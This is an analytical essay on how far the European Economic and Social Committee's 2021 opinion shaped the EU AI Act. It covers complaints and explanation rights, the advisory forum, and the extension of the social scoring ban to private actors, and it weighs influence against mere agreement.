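By 2026, the Committee was recommending that the deadlines for high-risk systems match the availability of standards and the capacity of the bodies that do outside checks. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary of its opinion on the amendment, also warned against lowering the AI Act's safeguards. The European Commission's reply, also titled *Digital Omnibus* (2026), welcomed the Committee's support for a delay but insisted on a clear time limit, so that central rules would not remain inapplicable indefinitely. Lawmakers set fixed dates for the high-risk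 systems.

The same reply suggests that the two institutions had partly swapped positions since 2021. The Committee had apparently suggested lighter rules for AI used inside companies. The European Commission answered that the law already left most such uses alone, and that recruitment systems should stay high-risk even when a company uses them only within its own group. But the Committee also asked for an extra safeguard, that providers who decide their own system is not high-risk should have to be transparent about this to the authorities. The European Union kept the duty to register such systems but reduced the information required.

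### Complaints, explanations and redress

The 2021 opinion asked for a complaints and redress mechanism. The European Commission replied that existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and data protection already provided remedies. It said the authorities enforcing those laws could ask for information about an AI system, and that the new documentation duties would make violations easier to prove. It also promised to adapt the rules on civil liability.

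The AI Act lets people complain but gives them little redress. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This goes further than the Committee's request in one respect, because the complainant need not have suffered harm. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the article does not entitle anyone to compensation or a new decision. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises, including AI built into the largest online platforms.

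Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses an AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III.

The opinion's changes to the proposal would help a job applicant rejected by a screening program. The employer would have to disclose that it used the program and, if asked, explain the program's role. The applicant could complain if the employer or the provider had broken the rules, but would still have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, for compensation.

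The postponement delays most of this. Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, so people can already complain about banned practices, at least where their country has an authority in place. Article 86 formally applies too, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which does not take effect until December 2027. The exemption for older systems covers the organisations that use them as well as their providers, so an applicant rejected by an older program may have no right to an explanation even after that date.

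Consumer organisations can also go to court on behalf of many people at once and seek compensation, because the AI Act extends the EU's law on collective actions to breaches of its own rules. This comes closest to the redress the Committee wanted, but it does not help job applicants or employees, who are not acting as consumers.

The Commission kept only part of its promise on liability. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers losses such as injury and damaged property, but would not compensate someone for a lost job opportunity. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

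The right to an explanation also depends on which services are on the high-risk list. The only essential private service the proposal listed was credit scoring. The Committee asked for access to other such services to be covered, but the European Commission declined because it had not found enough evidence of high risk. Lawmakers added risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance to point 5 of Annex III, but not private renting, bank accounts or electricity contracts. Article 86 therefore requires a bank to explain an AI-assisted loan refusal, but does not require a landlord to explain an AI-assisted rejection of a tenant.

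### A say in how the law works

The Committee also wanted civil society to have a role in applying the law. The proposal would set up an AI Board of national representatives, which could consult outsiders if it wished. The Committee asked for regular, required exchanges between the Board and wider society, including the social partners and non-governmental organisations. The European Commission replied that the option in its draft was enough.

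Lawmakers created a permanent advisory forum in Article 67. It advises the Board and the Commission, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. Its members come from industry, small firms, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The article does not mention the social partners, though a recital does.

This goes beyond the Commission's proposal and meets much of the Committee's request. The Commission must consult the forum when it asks for technical standards, which matter because providers will use them to assess their own systems. But the Commission appoints the forum's members, and neither it nor the Board has to follow the forum's advice.

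## How far the opinion influenced the AI Act

Many of the Committee's demands have a counterpart in the AI Act, but a counterpart shows only that the lawmakers and the Committee agreed. The opinion influenced the Act if the lawmakers would have written something different without it. Four tests help to tell influence from agreement:

- Match: does the law do what the Committee demanded?
- Timing: did the Committee make the demand before the lawmakers acted, and before anyone else made it?
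- Citation: do the lawmakers' documents give the opinion as a reason?
- Necessity: would the lawmakers have made the change without the opinion?

The tests differ in strength. A demand that lawmakers refused can hardly have shaped the law. Early timing makes influence possible but does not show it. A missing citation counts only slightly against influence, because lawmakers seldom say where they got an idea. Necessity comes closest to the definition of influence, but nobody can test it directly, because that would require rerunning the negotiations without the opinion.

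### Which demands the lawmakers adopted

The table compares the main demands with the AI Act as amended in 2026.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring by private bodies | Adopted |
| Line between scoring and evaluation based on relevance | Refused |
| Wider ban on manipulation | Partly adopted |
| Wide bans on biometric and emotion recognition | Partly adopted |
| Simpler definition of AI, with no list of techniques | Partly adopted |
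| Rules for systems already in use | Partly adopted |
| More uses on the high-risk list | Partly adopted |
| Duty on providers to act when meeting the requirements leaves too much harm | Refused |
| Five further requirements for high-risk systems | Partly adopted |
| Certain decisions reserved for people | Refused |
| Outside checks on every high-risk system | Refused |
| Workers informed and involved in decisions about AI at work | Partly adopted |
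| Job protection for workers who oversee AI | Refused |
| Complaints and redress mechanism | Partly adopted |
| Required exchanges with civil society | Partly adopted |

The lawmakers adopted one of these fifteen demands in full, nine in part and five not at all. These totals depend on how the opinion is divided into demands. If the two on social scoring were counted as one, no demand would have been adopted in full. The partly adopted demands also differ widely in how far they were met. The advisory forum comes close to what the Committee wanted for civil society, whereas workers got information about AI but no say over it.

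Most of the demands that lawmakers refused would have put new duties on companies or employers. Extending the social scoring ban burdened them less, because lawmakers kept the conditions that leave ordinary credit scoring and staff evaluation legal. This difference may explain the outcomes better than the quality of the Committee's arguments does.

### Social scoring: who asked first

The Committee's best claim to influence is the ban on private social scoring, which clearly matches what it asked for. The Committee raised the issue early, but others had already made similar recommendations. On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion calling for a ban on every type of social scoring. They noted that private companies, such as social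 media firms, could also do it. The High-Level Expert Group, on which Muller sat, had recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI in 2019.

The consumer organisation BEUC made the same demand on 7 October 2021, about two weeks after the Committee. Its *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021) called for a general ban on public or private bodies using AI to judge people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal attributes.

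In October, Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposal. It announced the extension to private actors in a progress report on 22 November, two months after the Committee's vote (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). The Council issued the compromise text under the same title on 29 November (Council of the EU, 2021).

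The other advisory body on the proposal, the European Committee of the Regions, represents local and regional authorities. It adopted its opinion, *European approach to artificial intelligence* (2021), on 1 and 2 December, too late to affect the Slovenian text. The opinion did not support the EESC on this point. It proposed banning general-purpose scoring by public authorities but not private scoring.

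Neither lawmaking institution returned to the narrower ban after November 2021. The European Commission's *Council of EU* confirms that the Council's general approach, its position for negotiations with the Parliament, still covered private actors. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including service access restrictions* dates this position to 6 December 2022.

The Parliament later took the same position. Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *AI Act* that its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had circulated compromise amendments on 24 February 2023 that extended the ban to private entities. The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 also dropped the limit to public authorities. When the two institutions reached their political agreement in December 2023, they already agreed that the ban should cover private actors.

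The autumn of 2021 is therefore the decisive period. The opinion was available throughout, so the Committee could have influenced the Slovenian text. By February 2023, the Parliament could have taken the idea from the Council, the data protection authorities, campaigners or its own members.

### Social scoring: what the documents cite

The Slovenian presidency said it had based its changes to the text on the member states' written submissions and discussions within the Council. Its progress report mentions the Committee's opinion only in a list of the bodies consulted, with a link but no comment on its content. The joint opinion of the data protection authorities appears in the same list, also without comment.

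The final Act's citation of the Committee's opinion is no evidence of influence, because officials evidently inserted such citations in advance. The preamble of the compromise text already cites the Committee's opinion in the standard formula. The next line uses the same formula for the Committee of the Regions, which had not yet adopted its opinion. The presidency also cited a European Central Bank opinion that it had listed as pending a week earlier.

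A better clue to the opinion's influence is a sentence the presidency added to recital 17 of the compromise text, under which the ban on social scoring "should not affect lawful evaluation practices" carried out for one or more specific purposes. The Committee had also wanted to separate social scoring from acceptable evaluation, which Muller described in the EESC's press release as evaluation "for a certain purpose". The presidency thus addressed both of the Committee's points on social scoring in the same text.

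The likeness has a simpler explanation than the Committee's influence. The Commission's original recital already described the banned practice as scoring "for general purpose", so it was natural to describe the permitted practice as evaluation for a specific purpose. Extending the ban to companies also made it necessary to reassure banks, insurers and employers, which evaluate people all the time. The presidency also made legality the test, whereas the Committee had proposed relevance.

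The evidence of influence is stronger for the member states' comments than for the committee's opinion. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 governments, Poland asked for Article 5 to cover more kinds of vulnerability than age and disability. A month later the presidency added people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. It credited the written comments for its changes in general, which links Poland's request to the addition but does not prove that Poland caused it. The Council published the table with some passages deleted, so the public record of which government asked for what is incomplete.

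### Social scoring: would it have happened anyway?

This change would probably have happened without the Committee's opinion. The data protection authorities had made the same demand three months earlier, and with more legal authority, since they enforce the EU's data protection law. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* reports that many commentators had also found the draft too soft on private actors who manipulate consumers, and suggests that the Council's changes might be a first reaction to this criticism.

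National parliaments also raised questions. On 5 February, the European Commission (2022) replied to the Dutch Senate's concerns about the scope of the bans. It repeated its reasons for covering only public authorities but added that the co-legislators might consider extending the bans to private actors, which suggests that it would not strongly defend its narrower version.

The Parliament also had its own research on how the proposal treated public and private bodies differently. *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (Georgieva and Timan, 2022), written for the Parliament's science and technology panel, examined these differences in three areas, manipulation, social scoring and biometrics, and offered policy options for each. Members of the Parliament could therefore have learned of the issue without reading the Committee's opinion.

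The best argument for the Committee's influence is that its members include employers. A government worried about burdens on business might discount BEUC, which speaks for consumers, and the data protection authorities, which speak for privacy. Few of the Committee's employers can have voted against its opinion, which suggested that organised business could accept the wider ban. This may have made the change easier for hesitant governments such as Denmark, which told the Council that the prohibited categories were already very broad and needed narrowing. But the presidency did not mention the employers' support, and governments could have asked companies for their views directly.

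The opinion may therefore have added some support for a change that was already likely, but the public record does not justify a stronger claim.

### The other demands

On biometrics, the Committee mostly repeated the data protection authorities. Their joint opinion had already called for nearly the same bans, with the same exception for health uses of emotion recognition. The Committee's main addition was to cover private premises. BEUC also asked for a ban on emotion recognition and said it was following the authorities. If outside advice influenced the lawmakers' partial bans, the authorities' advice probably mattered more than the Committee's.

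The Slovenian text also moved away from the Committee's position on biometrics. It added the protection of critical infrastructure and the search for convicted offenders to the purposes for which police could use live identification. The Committee wanted to strengthen the ban on such use, so the presidency was probably not working from the opinion when it widened the exceptions.

The Committee's demand to cover telecoms and internet infrastructure is more likely to have influenced the Act. The presidency added digital infrastructure to the high-risk list in the same text, and BEUC's main recommendations do not include it. However, the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society was negotiating the Act, and its officials, who deal with telecoms networks in their work, may have recognised the importance of these networks without the Committee's opinion.

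The complaints mechanism in the final law resembles BEUC's request more than the Committee's. BEUC asked lawmakers to create a right to complain to a national authority and a right to an explanation, and to add the AI Act to the annex of the EU's directive on collective actions. They did all three in some form. The Committee had asked for redress in general terms, so its request was easier to satisfy and is harder to trace in the final law. The Netherlands had also told the Council in October 2021 that it was studying whether people affected by AI had enough legal protection.

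Like the Committee, BEUC and the data protection authorities supported outside checks on high-risk systems, but lawmakers kept self-assessment for most of them. Support from several respected bodies was evidently not enough to get an expensive demand adopted, so the Committee's opinion alone is less likely to have been decisive on other points.

The Committee of the Regions proposed an amendment to Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, that included the same wider harms as the EESC's redraft of ten weeks earlier, among them harm to democracy. It may have borrowed the idea from the EESC, or both may have taken it from a common source. The co-legislators left harm to democracy out of the Act.

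The influence of trade unions is harder to separate from the Committee's because unions are represented on it. The European Trade Union Confederation set out its demands on AI in a July 2020 resolution, before the Act was proposed, and in December 2022 it called for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. When the Committee and the unions asked for the same thing, the Committee was partly passing on a union demand.

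The protection of labour law shows that a clause can match the Committee's concerns and still come from elsewhere. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* records that Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese member of the Parliament, proposed an amendment adding a recital to protect national labour law, collective agreements and the right to strike. The Committee had also raised the right to strike, but recital 9 of the adopted Act protects it in words similar to the amendment's.

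But the amendment does not cite the Committee, and much of its wording comes from the EU's 2006 Services Directive. It even refers to "Community law", a term the EU largely stopped using after the Lisbon Treaty of 2009. Leitão-Marques, or whoever drafted the text, apparently started from a clause that EU lawmakers had used for years.

### The Committee's claim of success

The Committee presented the December 2023 agreement as a success. Sandra Parthie, then president of the section that had prepared the opinion, wrote in *AI Act* that the text "enshrines into law several crucial recommendations we made" in September 2021. Her example was the ban on social scoring, "irrespective of who performs it".

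This claim of agreement is fair on social scoring. "Several" is generous, because the only main demand that lawmakers adopted in full concerned social scoring, although they adopted others in part. Parthie also endorsed the agreement on continuous engagement of organised civil society in decisions about AI, "including in the important area of labour relations". The advisory forum supports the point about civil society, but a duty only to inform workers hardly supports the point about labour relations.

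Parthie did not write that the opinion had caused any of these changes, but a reader could easily infer that it did. The statement also omits that the data protection authorities had asked for the same ban earlier.

The Committee tried to reach the Parliament through an AI summit, announced for 8 November 2021 and organised with the Parliament's special committee on AI. The Act was to be one of the summit's three subjects. The date was well chosen because it fell two weeks before the Slovenian progress report and before the Parliament had decided which of its committees would handle the proposal. But the special committee had no power to amend the proposal, and the Council made the first change on social scoring.

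### Evidence on the Committee's influence in general

Political scientists have studied whether a body that can advise but not vote can affect EU law. In *Consultative Committees in the European Union*, Panke, Hönnige and Gollub (2015) modelled the EU's two advisory committees as senders of advice that lawmakers may or may not take up. They tested the model with a quantitative analysis and three case studies, on the European citizens' initiative, cross-border groupings of regional authorities and the liberalisation of postal services. They found that the committees sometimes influence policy, depending on their capacities and incentives and on what the lawmakers already want.

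The opinion on the AI Act met these conditions fairly well. Muller had helped to write the ethics guidelines that the Commission drew on, and few lawmakers in 2021 knew the subject as well as she did. Many of them also disliked social scoring already. The second condition makes influence harder to prove, because lawmakers who are ready to accept advice are also the most likely to have reached the same conclusion without it.

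The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026) examined how both committees produced their opinions between 2019 and 2024, including whether the EESC's opinions on mandatory referrals, such as the one on the AI Act, arrived in time to be useful. Of the 281 opinions the auditors could assess, 237 (84 per cent) came before the vote in the responsible parliamentary committee. The EESC met the deadlines set by the institutions for 71 per cent of all 336 mandatory referrals.

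The AI Act opinion may have missed the Parliament's usual three-month deadline by about two weeks, counting from the referral of 7 June. The delay hardly mattered, because the auditors consider the best time to deliver an opinion to be before the first debate in the parliamentary committee, and in September 2021 that debate was still months away. Lateness therefore cannot explain why the lawmakers refused so many of the Committee's demands.

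The auditors also found that the EESC does not systematically track whether its recommendations end up in legislation. It counts opinions, media mentions and followers, and its sections collect feedback from the institutions but do not store it centrally. It has published one report on "success stories", covering 11 of the more than a thousand opinions in the period. The Committee therefore has no systematic record to support a claim like Parthie's. It also has no formal cooperation agreement with the Council, where the social scoring ban first changed.

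To show that an assessment was possible, the auditors used AI tools to compare ten EESC opinions with the Commission's proposals and the final laws. They found a possible correlation in nine cases, but said this could not establish a causal link. In one of the nine, the Committee had opposed a definition in a law on protected food names, and lawmakers later removed it. In describing this case, the auditors do not consider who else had opposed the definition. The rate of nine in ten is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a long opinion contains dozens of recommendations, and at least one is likely to resemble something in a law that changed over several years.

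The auditors' examples of own-initiative opinions have the same problem. They link the Commission's 2025 housing plan to a 2020 EESC opinion and, in a separate example, to the Committee of the Regions, which had called for a European housing agenda in 2017. Both bodies may have influenced the plan, but neither example shows how much.

Their example on water policy is better supported. In October 2023, 36 members of the Parliament signed a joint letter with the EESC supporting its call for an EU "Blue Deal", and a parliamentary resolution of May 2025 refers directly to the Committee's work. These documents show that lawmakers had read the Committee's proposals and wanted to use them. For the AI Act, the Slovenian presidency's papers show only that the Council had received the opinion.
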